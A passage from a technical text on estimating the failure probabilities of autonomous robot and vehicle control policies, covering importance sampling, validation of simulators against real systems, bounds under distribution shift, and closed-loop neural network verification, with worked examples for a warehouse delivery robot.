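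Splitting doesn't require the tester to choose a family of distributions, but the copies have to spread through the whole dangerous region. According to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), which combines splitting with importance sampling, too few samples at each level can make the estimate very inaccurate.

### Driving and rocket studies, 2018 to 2023

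O'Kelly and colleagues tested two driving policies on a simulated 2 km stretch of highway with five other cars. They trained models of the other drivers on recorded traffic, then used the cross-entropy method to adjust about 500 variables, including the cars' starting positions and 404 weights in the driver model. In scenarios from the final samplers, other cars boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it were 20% faster. These samplers produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

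That range does not include the episodes used to find the sampler. For the rarest event with the policy that used laser data, 1.3 million plain episodes gave a probability of 1.24 ± 0.31 in 100,000, and 100,000 weighted episodes gave 1.98 ± 0.89. Finding the sampler took another 500,000 episodes. A plain test with the same total of 600,000 episodes would have had a standard error of about 0.45 in 100,000, half that of the weighted estimate. The camera-based policy needed only 20,000 episodes to find its sampler, so for the rarest event the method saved effort even with those episodes included.

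*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hard levels of splitting with gradual ones. The method uses the gradient of the safety measure to move samples towards failure, and a neural network reshapes successive distributions so that they overlap more. The table shows the root-mean-square relative error over ten trials, with equal budgets of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator runs.

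| System | Failures per 100,000 | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 24 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing policy A | about 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing policy B | about 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did worse than plain sampling on the hill-climbing car, whose failures lie in a thin, irregular region that the copies had trouble exploring. Other researchers had formally verified this controller for every starting position within a range, but only for a car starting at rest. Small random starting speeds caused the failures in the table. The two racing policies had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, although policy A's failure probability was more than twice policy B's.

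Feng, Sun and colleagues dealt with irrelevant disturbances in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). Their simulated cars drive normally most of the time, and a neural network chooses when one of them makes a dangerous move. Most moments in traffic carry no risk of a crash and only add noise to training, so Feng and colleagues removed them from the training data, which eliminated 99.3% of time steps in one experiment.

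On a two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in about 1 of 6 million normal episodes and 1 of 300 episodes with the trained traffic. The new method needed 91,000 episodes, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million that plain sampling needed for the same precision. The trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times more common, but uneven weights eliminated roughly nine-tenths of the possible reduction in episodes. Feng and colleagues also found that a simpler training scheme, in which the network learned only from traffic it generated itself, underestimated the crash rate.

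### A commercial truck planner

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested how a commercial truck's driving software responded when another vehicle cut in front of the truck. The truck never collided in 2,000 ordinary episodes with noise in the vehicle's measured position, which supports a collision probability of at most 0.15% for that noise model. They then trained two samplers on 1,000 episodes each and evaluated each on 300 more. Adaptive stress testing, the search method described earlier, caused collisions in 94.6% of episodes. A diffusion model, repeatedly retrained on the most dangerous noise sequences, caused only nine collisions, but with noise that was far more likely to occur.

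Neither result is a collision probability under P₀, and Warner and colleagues do not estimate one. To do so, they would have to weight each collision by the density of its noise sequence under P₀ divided by that sequence's density under the sampler. Stress testing also tended to find one type of collision repeatedly, so even a weighted estimate could miss other types.

### When a sampler misses a failure mode

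Suppose the shelf on the robot's other side is closer, so that the robot also fails if its position error is below −10.5 cm (X < −3.5). This second failure mode has a probability of 23.3 in 100,000, which brings the total probability of failure to 26.4 in 100,000.

A tester who knows only the first mode draws 1,000 episodes from the sampler centred at 4. The estimate is about 3.2 in 100,000, with an apparent relative error of 7%, but the true probability is more than eight times as high. The estimator is still unbiased because the sampler can produce values below −3.5. But such values occur only about 3 times in 10¹⁴ draws, and each would have a weight of at least 3.6 billion. Almost every test therefore gives an estimate that is far too low, and nothing in its results shows this.

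Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that this happens in a general version of the example and showed it in an experiment with two failure modes. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the modes, and its estimates were about 50% too low even though their reported relative error was usually below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. A mixture of two normal distributions gave accurate results.

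In the shelf example, drawing half the episodes from a sampler centred at 4 and half from one centred at −3.5 gives a relative error of 10% with about 680 episodes. Each episode's weight has to use the density of the whole mixture. The tester has to know about both modes to set this up, so a varied search for failures should come before the estimate.

### Checking for missed modes and uneven weights

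A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², calculated over the failed episodes. It falls sharply when a few large weights dominate. But it uses only the failures that the sampler found, so in the example with the missed mode it would be about 180, which looks adequate.

Comparing the sampler with plain sampling at an easier threshold is more useful. If the tester counts every episode in which the robot comes within 6 cm of a shelf, the two conditions become X > 2 and X < −1.5. The sampler centred at 4 estimates the probability at about 2.3%. A plain test of 1,000 episodes gives about 9%, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so the sampler must be missing some of these episodes. This check fails if the missed failure mode produces no near misses, for example when a software crash causes a collision without warning. Repeating the estimate with different samplers and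 starting points can help in such cases, though all of them may miss the same mode.

Testers can also draw some episodes from P₀ itself, a precaution called defensive importance sampling. If a share α comes from the special sampler and the rest from P₀, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With α at 50%, the limit is 2 instead of billions. A test of 1,000 episodes would still have only an 11% chance of finding the second mode, and a 95% chance would take about 26,000 episodes. But when a failure from that mode does appear, its weight of 2 raises both the estimate and its standard error, a sign that the special sampler is incomplete.

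### Upper bounds for weighted results

The Clopper–Pearson bound does not apply to weighted failures, since each one can count for a different amount. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a bound for defensive importance sampling:

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Here V is the sample variance of the weighted results, W is the maximum weight 1/(1 − α), and β is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. The bound remains valid when the sampler misses a mode, because W accounts for failures that didn't appear in the test.

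For a simulated drone with a failure probability of about 1.37%, a million weighted episodes gave an upper bound of 1.38%, while a million unweighted episodes gave 1.43%. Dietrich and colleagues note that the advantage of weighting shrinks when the sampler does not match the failure region well.

The bound is much less useful for very rare failures. With 95% confidence and α at 50%, its last term is about 17/N, while a plain test without failures gives a bound of 3/N. Getting that term alone down to the delivery robot's limit of 1 in 1,000 takes more than 17,000 episodes, while a plain test needs 2,995 episodes without a failure. A tester could use a smaller W after proving that every possible failure has a low weight, but the proof requires knowing where failures can occur.

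Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, can bound the probability of much rarer failures by assuming that if some conditions cause a failure, more extreme conditions always do too. Any conditions milder in every respect than those of a passing episode must then be safe, and the method treats nearly everything else as a possible failure. A neural network approximates the boundary of this possible-failure region, and the method centres a sampler on the most likely point of each part of the region. The region's probability is an upper limit on the failure probability p, apart from sampling error.

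In the experiments, the bounds contained the true probability wherever it could be calculated, even when it was around 10⁻²⁴. But the assumption can fail for a real machine. If the delivery robot sways at 15 kg and is stable at 40 kg, a pass at 40 kg doesn't show that it is stable with lighter loads, and the upper bound could be too low. The tester would have to check the assumption for every factor and for combinations of factors.

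### Dependence on the assumed distribution

All these methods estimate the probability of failure under P₀, and an error in P₀ can change the estimate far more than sampling error does. The table repeats the original shelf example, in which the policy fails only when the position error exceeds 12 cm, for other distributions of that error.

| Distribution of the error | Failure probability | Compared with the original |
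|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 2.4 cm | 2.9 in 10 million | 110 times lower |
| Normal, standard deviation 3.0 cm | 3.2 in 100,000 | |
| Normal, standard deviation 3.6 cm | 4.3 in 10,000 | 14 times higher |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom, standard deviation 3.0 cm | 3.1 in 1,000 | about 100 times higher |

The third row has a standard deviation of 1.2 in the original units. That 20% difference is about the 95% margin of error from 50 independent measurements of the position error. The company would need about 14,000 independent measurements to reduce the uncertainty from the standard deviation to the level of the 10% sampling error, and this would work only if the errors were normally distributed. Running more simulated episodes would not reduce this uncertainty.

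The tester can reuse the same episodes to see how much the assumed P₀ matters, because changing it changes only the weights. The 450 episodes centred at 4 also give a good estimate for a standard deviation of 3.6 cm. A report should therefore give the failure probability for every distribution that fits the measurements reasonably well. Sinha and colleagues, whose method treats P₀ as known, mention the stricter option of calculating the highest failure probability over a set of distributions close to P₀.

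O'Kelly and colleagues say their approach is most useful when P₀ is accurate. They learned the other drivers' behaviour from recorded traffic, but chose the distributions of the cars' starting positions and speeds themselves. Their probabilities therefore apply to the scenario they defined and are not crash rates for highway driving in general.

Warner and colleagues chose a noise model meant as an upper limit so that they wouldn't have to measure the truck's sensors. The standard deviation of the distance error was 1 m plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle. They argue that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe, but this doesn't follow if the real errors last longer. Their model draws a new error at every time step, and a smaller but constant error could do more harm, as in the earlier comparison of noise models.

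## Checking the simulator against the real system

An estimated failure probability describes the simulator, even when the test conditions follow the right distribution. If the simulated delivery robot stops within 0.5 m and the real one needs 0.8 m, a million more simulated episodes will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot programs written by AI models, notes that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in a simulator carries over to the real machine.

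### How a simulator misleads

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap for robot arms to simulated images that look different from real ones and to inaccurate physics, especially of contact and friction. Motor and timing errors also contribute. The table gives examples for the delivery robot.

| Error in the simulator | Possible effect | Check on the real robot |
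|---|---|---|
| Contact: the tyres grip too well | The real robot needs more room to stop | Measure stopping distances on each floor with several loads |
| Actuators: the motors respond instantly | Steering that is smooth in simulation oscillates | Record each command and the wheel's response |
| Sensors: the laser detects every surface | The real robot drives into shiny film wrap | Compare logged readings with surveyed positions |
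| Timing: no delay between reading and action | The real robot brakes too late | Compare time stamps along the whole loop |

Some errors are visible in the simulator's output, such as the sideways forces in the J-turn study, which no tyre could supply. Other errors appear only when a policy exploits them. Suppose the simulated tyres behave correctly at low speed but grip too well in fast turns. A hand-written policy that never turns fast gets matching results in simulation and on the real floor. A policy trained in the simulator learns to turn fast because it saves time, and then skids on the real floor. The tester therefore has to repeat the comparison for each new policy, even if the simulator accurately predicted how earlier ones would perform.

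Testing a policy in a second simulator with separately written physics is an easy first check. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) trained a policy for a small boat in one simulator and tested it in another before trying it on the water. A policy that relies on a quirk of the first simulator will probably do worse in the second. But both simulators used the same measured values for drag and thrust, so an error in those values would have affected both.

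### What the company needs from the simulator

How accurate the simulator must be depends on its purpose. To choose between releases 3.2 and 3.3, the company only needs the release that is better in reality to score higher in simulation. To find failures, it needs simulated collisions to occur under the conditions that cause real ones. Simulated collisions that never happen in reality waste time but don't hide a danger. To claim at most one collision per 1,000 deliveries, the company needs the simulated collision rate itself to be right, or a reliable estimate of how wrong it is.

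Most published comparisons measure how well a simulator ranks policies. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates. If policy i succeeds at rate xᵢ in simulation and yᵢ in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also takes into account how serious each ranking error is. For every policy, the tester looks at the other policies that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real difference in success rate among them, and averages these values:

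MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ| × 1{simulator reverses i and j}

Here are four invented policies for the delivery robot.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 80% |
| D | 70% | 90% |

The correlation is exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0, although every simulated success rate is 20 points too high. The simulator leads to the right choice, policy D, but D fails 10% of the time in simulation and 30% of the time on the real system. If the company had set a limit of 15%, D would pass in simulation even though its real failure rate is twice the limit. A report should therefore also give the average difference between simulated and real rates.

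If the simulator instead swapped the scores of C and D, the MMRV would be 0.05, since two of the four policies would each have a violation of 10 points. Swapping A and D would raise it to 0.25.

### Five policies and three simulators

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five vision-language-action policies on nine tabletop tasks, using three simulated benchmarks and a real robot arm. It covers 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real episodes with changes to the images, the layout, the instructions or the objects. The table shows each simulator's average over the types of change it supports.

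| Simulator | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |

The averages conceal large differences. VLA-Arena's Pearson correlation was 0.987 for changed instructions and 0.241 for changed images.

Five policies are too few to measure a correlation well. At that sample size, a single Pearson correlation of 0.785 has an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to nearly 1, and a random ordering would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Averaging over types of change helps only a little because the policies are the same each time. Each policy has 45 real runs for each type of change (five on each of nine tasks), so its real success rate is also uncertain, with a standard error of up to 7.5 percentage points. The average rank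 violations for REALM (3 points) and VLA-Arena (6 points) are smaller than that.

REALM and VLA-Arena did equally well on the simplest decision, which policy to choose. Both ranked π0.5 first under every type of change. On the real robot, π0.5 came first under three types and second under the fourth.

The comparison of failures is more relevant to safety testing. For each policy, *A Practical Recipe* scores a type of change by

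I = (highest success rate − success rate under this change) / (highest − lowest success rate)

where the highest and lowest are over all the types of change. The most harmful type scores 1 and the least harmful scores 0. These are the averages over the five policies:

| | Images | Instructions | Layout | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
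| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | Not tested |

REALM ranks the four types in the same order as the real-robot tests. A tester who relied on VLA-Arena would test mostly layouts and overlook unfamiliar objects, which caused the most trouble in reality. Part of that difference may arise because each simulator used its own set of objects. The score also omits the size of the effect, so a matching profile doesn't mean that the simulated failure rates are right. A policy whose success rate ranges from 90% down to 88% gets the same scores of 0 and 1 as one whose rate ranges from 90% down to 10%.

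Tuning the policies on a little simulator data raised REALM's average Spearman correlation from 0.700 to 0.875. The best results came from 10 demonstrations per task. With 20, the simulator and the real robots agreed less about which changes do most harm than they had with no tuning, perhaps because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulator. Unless the company installs the tuned network on its robots, the simulated results describe a different network from the one in the warehouse. The higher correlation also needs to be confirmed on policies that weren't used to choose the number of demonstrations, because the real results were used to identify 10 as the best number.

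### Correcting the simulated rate with paired trials

Paired trials can turn a biased simulator into a valid estimate of the real success rate. The method that Badithela and colleagues call SureSim runs many simulated episodes and repeats a random selection of them on the real robot. It then adds the average difference between the real and simulated outcomes to the simulated average:

estimate = mean of simulated outcomes + mean of (real − simulated) over the pairs

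Suppose the delivery robot makes 50 real deliveries, of which 40 succeed, and the company replays each one in two different simulators.

| Result of the pair | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 39 | 39 |
| Success only in simulation | 8 | 2 |
| Success only in reality | 1 | 1 |
| Failure in both | 2 | 8 |
| Mean difference, real − simulated | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.057 | 0.035 |

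Each pair's difference is −1, 0 or 1. With simulator 1, nine of the 50 pairs disagree, so the variance is 9/50 − 0.14² = 0.16 and the standard error is √(0.16/50) = 0.057. With simulator 2, three pairs disagree, so the variance is 3/50 − 0.02² = 0.06 and the standard error is 0.035.

Suppose that 10,000 further simulated episodes give a success rate of 92% in simulator 1 and 80% in simulator 2. Both corrected estimates are 78%. The large simulated sample adds almost nothing to the standard error, so the precision depends on the pairs. The 50 real deliveries alone would give 80% with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057, so using simulator 1 does not improve precision. With simulator 2, the estimate is as precise as one from about 134 real deliveries.

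In general, the variance of the difference is

Var(real) + Var(simulated) − 2 Cov(real, simulated)

so the simulator helps only if the covariance is more than half the variance of the simulated outcomes. This covariance is over episodes of a single policy. A simulator can rank many policies correctly and still be poor at predicting which deliveries one of them will fail.

In the same pairs, simulator 1 reproduced two of the ten real failures and simulator 2 reproduced eight. A search for failures in simulator 1 could therefore miss most of the conditions in which the real robot fails.

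The standard errors above are approximations. SureSim calculates confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials, as long as the outcome has known limits, such as 0 and 1, and the tester draws the conditions independently from the distribution named in the claim. The tester also has to choose at random which conditions to repeat on the real robot. If staff choose the deliveries that are easiest to set up, the correction will apply only to deliveries like those.

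Badithela and colleagues tested the method on robot arms with two kinds of policy, and needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials to get similar intervals. They also describe a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help. For such cases, they offer a version that reserves a quarter of the permitted chance of error for an interval based on the real trials alone.

A saving of that size is useful for ordinary success rates, but paired trials do much less for rare collisions. A real collision either has a simulated counterpart or it doesn't, so

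P(real collision) ≤ P(simulated collision) + P(real collision without a simulated one)

If all 50 pairs agree, the last term could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. To lower that bound to the delivery robot's limit of 0.1%, the company would need 2,995 pairs with no unpredicted collision, even if the simulated robot never collided. A test without a simulator would need the same number of real deliveries. Pairs are more informative about continuous measurements. If the simulator always underestimates the stopping distance by 10 cm, a few pairs are enough to find and correct the error.

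### A boat in simulation and on the water

Batista and colleagues ran matched trials with a 1.35 m catamaran that has two thrusters and collects floating waste by driving over it. They tested it under 14 conditions, including position delays, noise in the target's location, added weight and a weakened thruster. In each condition, the boat had to reach the same 15 target positions in simulation and on the water, for a total of 210 simulated and 210 field trials. A trial succeeded if the boat passed within 15 cm of the target on its first approach.

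| Condition | Simulated success | Field success |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100% | 100% |
| Right thruster's command halved | 100% | 93% |
| Policy trained without the thrust limiter | 93% | 73% |
| Same policy, with a 100 ms position delay | 67% | 60% |
| Each of the other ten conditions | 100% | 100% |

Overall success rates were close, at 204 of 210 in simulation and 199 of 210 on the water. Ten of the 11 field failures involved a policy trained without the thrust limiter. This software in the boat's controller restricts how fast the thrust can change, so going from full reverse to full forward can take about two seconds. Batista and colleagues discovered the limiter by measuring the signal sent to the motors, then trained one policy with the limiter in the training simulator and one without. The policy trained without it swung from side to side on the way to the target.

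The simulator for the matched trials did include the limiter, and it predicted this fault well. Unnecessary rotation rose from about 0.2 radians to 2.2 in simulation and to 2.15 on the water. That policy's success rates were further apart, at 93% and 73%, but the gap is only three trials out of 15. Rotation was the better warning because it measured the fault in every trial, including the successful ones.

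The boat succeeded in the field as well as in simulation partly because the criterion was loose. With no disturbance, it passed an average of 2 cm from the target in simulation and 4 cm in the field, both far inside the 15 cm limit. If the limit had been 3 cm, the simulator would have wrongly predicted success. The simulator predicted energy use less well than success. With a 5.2 kg weight attached off-centre, it underestimated the effort per metre by 13%, probably because it did not fully represent the extra drag.

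Batista and colleagues define the gap between simulator and reality as the average absolute difference between matched trials, but their reported values equal the differences between the two averages in each condition. Comparing averages lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Individual trials may therefore still have differed where they report a gap of zero, as they do for several measurements.

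The policy trained with the limiter failed once in 180 field trials. The upper bound on its failure probability would be 2.6% if the trials were independent, but they repeated the same 15 target positions. The targets also stood still, and the software calculated their positions without using the camera. In later trials with the camera and real bottles, the boat collected 35 of 40 bottles on its own. The other five had drifted out of the work area, and an operator had to steer the boat to them. The matched trials could not have revealed this problem because the targets did not drift in either the simulator or the field.

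### Testing a new policy on the old policy's data

Paired trials require the company to run the new policy on the real robot before it knows whether the policy is safe. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a method called Dejavu to avoid this. It needs a baseline policy that already works safely in production. Engineers train a candidate in the simulator, then use recordings of the baseline at work to estimate how the candidate would perform.

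The estimate uses importance weights. Each weight is the probability that the candidate would take the recorded actions divided by the probability that the baseline would. Suppose that when a person steps out, the baseline brakes hard 80% of the time and gently 20%, while the candidate would brake hard 90% of the time and gently 10%. A recorded collision after gentle braking then counts as half a collision, and one after hard braking counts as 1.125. As a delivery proceeds, the weight at each point is the product of these ratios for all the actions so far. The weighted average estimates the candidate's expected cost in the real warehouse without using the simulator.

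Dejavu calculates an upper confidence bound on that cost and approves the candidate once the bound is below the limit. The bound remains valid however often the tester checks it, so the test can stop as soon as the candidate passes. The approved candidate becomes the next baseline. To cover an unlimited series of updates, Dejavu divides a fixed total chance of error among its tests. In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess allowed a 10% chance that at least one deployed policy would exceed the limit, including 2.5% for the first policy.

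The guarantee holds however poor the simulator is, but it has other conditions:

- The cost at each step has a known maximum.
- The cumulative weights never exceed a known cap.
- Nobody trains or chooses the candidate using the current baseline's production data or test results.
- The first baseline is safe, or has passed a test of its own.
- The recorded episodes are independent, and neither the starting conditions nor the real dynamics change over time.

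The baseline also has to choose its actions partly at random, with known probabilities, and every action the candidate might take must have some chance of being chosen. Recordings of a robot that always brakes gently provide no evidence about hard braking. The method lowers any weight above the cap to the cap, which can make it underestimate the cost. The tester can check for this by computing the average weight, which should be 1 but falls when weights are capped.

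Long episodes make it hard to keep the weight under the cap. A 10-minute delivery at 20 commands per second has 12,000 steps. Suppose the baseline's commands are normally distributed, and the candidate shifts the average command by 1% of the standard deviation at every step. By the end, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of √12,000 × 0.01 = 1.1, and about 12% of deliveries have a weight above 2. The candidate therefore has to stay very close to the baseline or differ from it at only a few moments. Tangri and Calliess penalise large differences during training, which also limits how much each update can improve the policy.

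The test needs a lot of production data when failures are rare. If the candidate's expected cost is below the limit by a margin s, the expected number of episodes before approval is at least

2 ln(1/α) × Γ/s

where α is the permitted chance of error for that test and Γ is the largest possible weighted cost minus the limit. Suppose a collision costs 1 and ends the delivery, the cap on the weights is 2, the limit is 1 in 1,000 and α is 5%. A candidate that collides in 1 of 2,000 deliveries needs at least 24,000 recorded deliveries on average, and one that never collides needs about 12,000. Running the candidate itself would take 2,995 deliveries without a collision, but would expose staff to an untested policy. At 1,000 deliveries a day, the company would record 12,000 in 12 days of normal work. An approved candidate's α passes to the next test. After a rejection, the next test usually has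 a smaller α and needs more deliveries, although it can reuse those already recorded.

A poor simulator can make candidate policies look safer than they are. Their real margin s is then smaller than it was in simulation, so they need more data to pass the test or never pass it.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks: running under a speed limit, driving around hazards and crossing an icy grid. Dejavu deployed unsafe policies no more often than permitted, and it earned more reward than the other two methods that stayed safe. One of those, an earlier test based on recorded data, hardly improved its policy. In each task, however, the "production" environment was a second simulator, and the researchers deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. The experiments support the claim that Dejavu tolerates an inaccurate simulator, but they don't test whether a real robot's recordings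 would meet Dejavu's assumptions.

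## Conditions that were not tested

Deployment can change how often tested conditions occur, and it can introduce conditions that no test included. Suppose the warehouse has more damp floors than the test did. If the company knows the delivery robot's collision rate on damp floors, it can correct the overall rate by giving those episodes more weight. But if the cleaners switch to a product that leaves a slippery film, and no test floor had one, the company has no results to reweight.

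### Bounds on the failure rate in deployment

Let P(x) be the share of test episodes with conditions x, Q(x) the share in deployment, and f(x) the chance that the policy fails under those conditions. The failure probability is p = Σ P(x)f(x) in the test and q = Σ Q(x)f(x) in deployment. A company that knows every f(x) can calculate q. Usually it knows only an upper bound on p, so it needs an upper bound on q that holds whichever conditions caused the failures.

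The difference between the two rates is

q − p = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) f(x)

This is largest if the policy always fails where Q exceeds P and never fails elsewhere. The sum then equals the total variation distance, TV = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|, which gives

q ≤ p + TV

Another bound comes from writing each term of q as (Q(x)/P(x)) × P(x)f(x). If the ratio of deployment frequency to test frequency is never above R, then

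q ≤ R × p

The table applies both bounds to the robot's 1,000 successes, which support a p of at most 0.3%.

| Change from test to deployment | p + TV | R × p |
|---|---|---|
| Damp floors rise from 8% to 12% of deliveries | 4.3% | 0.45% |
| A rare condition rises from 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.39% | 3.0% |
| 2% of deliveries have new conditions | 2.3% | No limit |

Neither bound is always better. The ratio bound breaks down for new conditions because their test frequency is zero.

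Now suppose that a fraction ε of deployment episodes has new conditions and the rest follow the test distribution. With no evidence about the new conditions, the tester has to allow for failure in all of them:

q ≤ (1 − ε)p + ε

For the robot, with ε at 2%, the bound is 0.98 × 0.3% + 2%, or about 2.3%. Running more episodes of the old test would barely lower it, since it would still be 2% if p were zero. The bound can support the claim of one collision per 1,000 deliveries only if ε is below 0.1%.

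These bounds also require x to include everything that affects the outcome. If the records list a floor with cleaning film only as damp, f(x) for damp floors is higher in deployment than in the test, and the true rate can exceed all three limits.

### Why ε and the ratio are hard to estimate

The company can estimate ε from logs of real deliveries by an earlier release or by staff with carts. If the test covered the conditions in all of 1,000 logged deliveries, ε is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. The bounds on p and ε can each be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined bound holds with at least 90% confidence.

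This check is useless if the company built its test from the same logs, because the test then includes every logged condition. The company can instead count the deliveries whose conditions appear only once in the logs. If there are 20 of these among 1,000 deliveries, then roughly 2% of future deliveries will have conditions that are not in the logs. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

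Both methods need a rule for when two deliveries have the same conditions. If the measurements are fine enough, every delivery counts as new, while coarse categories can group a floor with spilled oil with floors that are only damp. Logs also omit any condition that nobody measured, and they can't include conditions that first appear later, such as new packaging.

To estimate the ratio, the company could train a classifier on equal numbers of test episodes and logged deliveries. If the classifier gives a probability c that an episode came from the warehouse, the estimated ratio for those conditions is c/(1 − c), so c = 0.9 gives a ratio of 9. But the bound depends on the largest ratio, which tends to occur where test episodes are rare and the estimate is least reliable. In the earlier grid of six factors with four levels each, 1,000 episodes would leave at least 3,096 of the 4,096 combinations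 empty.

An inaccurate simulator changes f(x) as well, and needs a different bound. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove that the expected safety cost on the real machine is at most

simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average model error per step

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. L is the most the expected future cost can change per unit change in the state, and the model error is the distance between the simulated and real next states. With γ at 0.99, the error is multiplied by 99, so if L is 0.1 per centimetre, an average error of 0.01 cm per step can add about 0.1 to the cost.

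As and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can estimate this error without data from the real machine. Their method uses disagreement between simulators with different physical settings as a substitute, and trains the policy to avoid states where they disagree. Policies trained this way kept two real robots within their safety limits. The substitute can still miss an error that all the simulators share, such as one caused by a cleaning film that none of them models.

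### Guarantees over a whole set of conditions

Mathematical analysis can cover every condition in a set without sampling any of them. A simple model of the delivery robot shows how. Let x be its sideways error in centimetres. At each step, the policy removes 20% of the error and a disturbance w of at most 1 cm adds to it:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.2xₜ + wₜ

The robot starts within 10 cm of its path, and there is a shelf 12 cm away on each side.

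A stability margin is the largest change in one property of the loop that still lets errors shrink to zero. If the motors are m times as strong as the model assumes, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.2m, so the loop is stable for every m between 0 and 10. When m is 1, the loop also stays stable with a delay of up to seven steps. When m is 2, the limit drops to three steps, so separate margins don't cover both changes at once. Doyle's 1978 result implies that engineers have to calculate the margins for each design.

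The calculation assumes a linear model and a change that stays constant. A neural network is not linear, so the margin holds only near the operating point where engineers approximated the network by a linear controller. Stability also doesn't guarantee safety. At m = 9.9 the loop is stable, but repeated disturbances of 1 cm can build up to an error of 50 cm, far past the shelf.

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the machine could reach. In the example, the error is within 9 cm after one step and 8.2 cm after two, so the robot can't touch a shelf. For a neural network, software can rarely compute the exact set, so it uses a larger one. Suppose it calculates the range of the policy's correction, ±2 cm, separately from the range of the position, ±10 cm. Adding these to the disturbance gives ±13 cm. The analysis is then inconclusive, because the larger set includes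 positions where the robot would touch a shelf, even though it could never reach them.

Splitting the starting positions can fix this. For errors between 0 and 10 cm, the correction lies between −2 and 0 cm, so the next error lies between −3 and 11 cm and clears the shelf. The other half is symmetrical. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates this. It puts straight-line bounds on each operation in the network and the physics, combines them, and splits any region where the result is inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of regions at once. The tool can prove a property, find a counterexample or run out of time.

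Each step of a reachability analysis starts from the previous step's enlarged set, so the excess accumulates. *Vancomycert* (2026), which verifies a drug delivery system, notes that this limits reachability tools to finite periods.

A barrier certificate can prove safety for unlimited time. It is a function B of the state that is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. The proof must show that if B is at most zero now, it will remain so at the next step under every permitted disturbance. For the robot, B = |x| − 10 works, because an error of up to 10 cm becomes at most 0.8 × 10 + 1 = 9 cm. This proof holds only if the model is right and the disturbance stays within its limit. If disturbances reach 3 cm, repeated pushes in one direction can raise the error towards 15 cm, so no certificate exists. For complicated systems, finding a suitable function is often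 the hardest part.

### What verification tools can handle

A safety claim for a control policy needs closed-loop verification, in which the network controls a machine over a period of time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) distinguishes this from open-loop verification, which checks a network's outputs for a set of inputs and so covers the network alone.

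In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested CLIPPER, a new closed-loop tool, on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and networks of about 50 to 500 hidden units. Four of the properties to be proved turned out to be false. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight. The table shows some of the results.

| System | State variables | Hidden units | Period covered | Result |
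|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 5 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 192 | 3 s | Proved in 3.5 s |
| Simple car model | 4 | 500 | 10 s | Proved in 79 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 128 | 6 s | Proved in 865 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s | Inconclusive |
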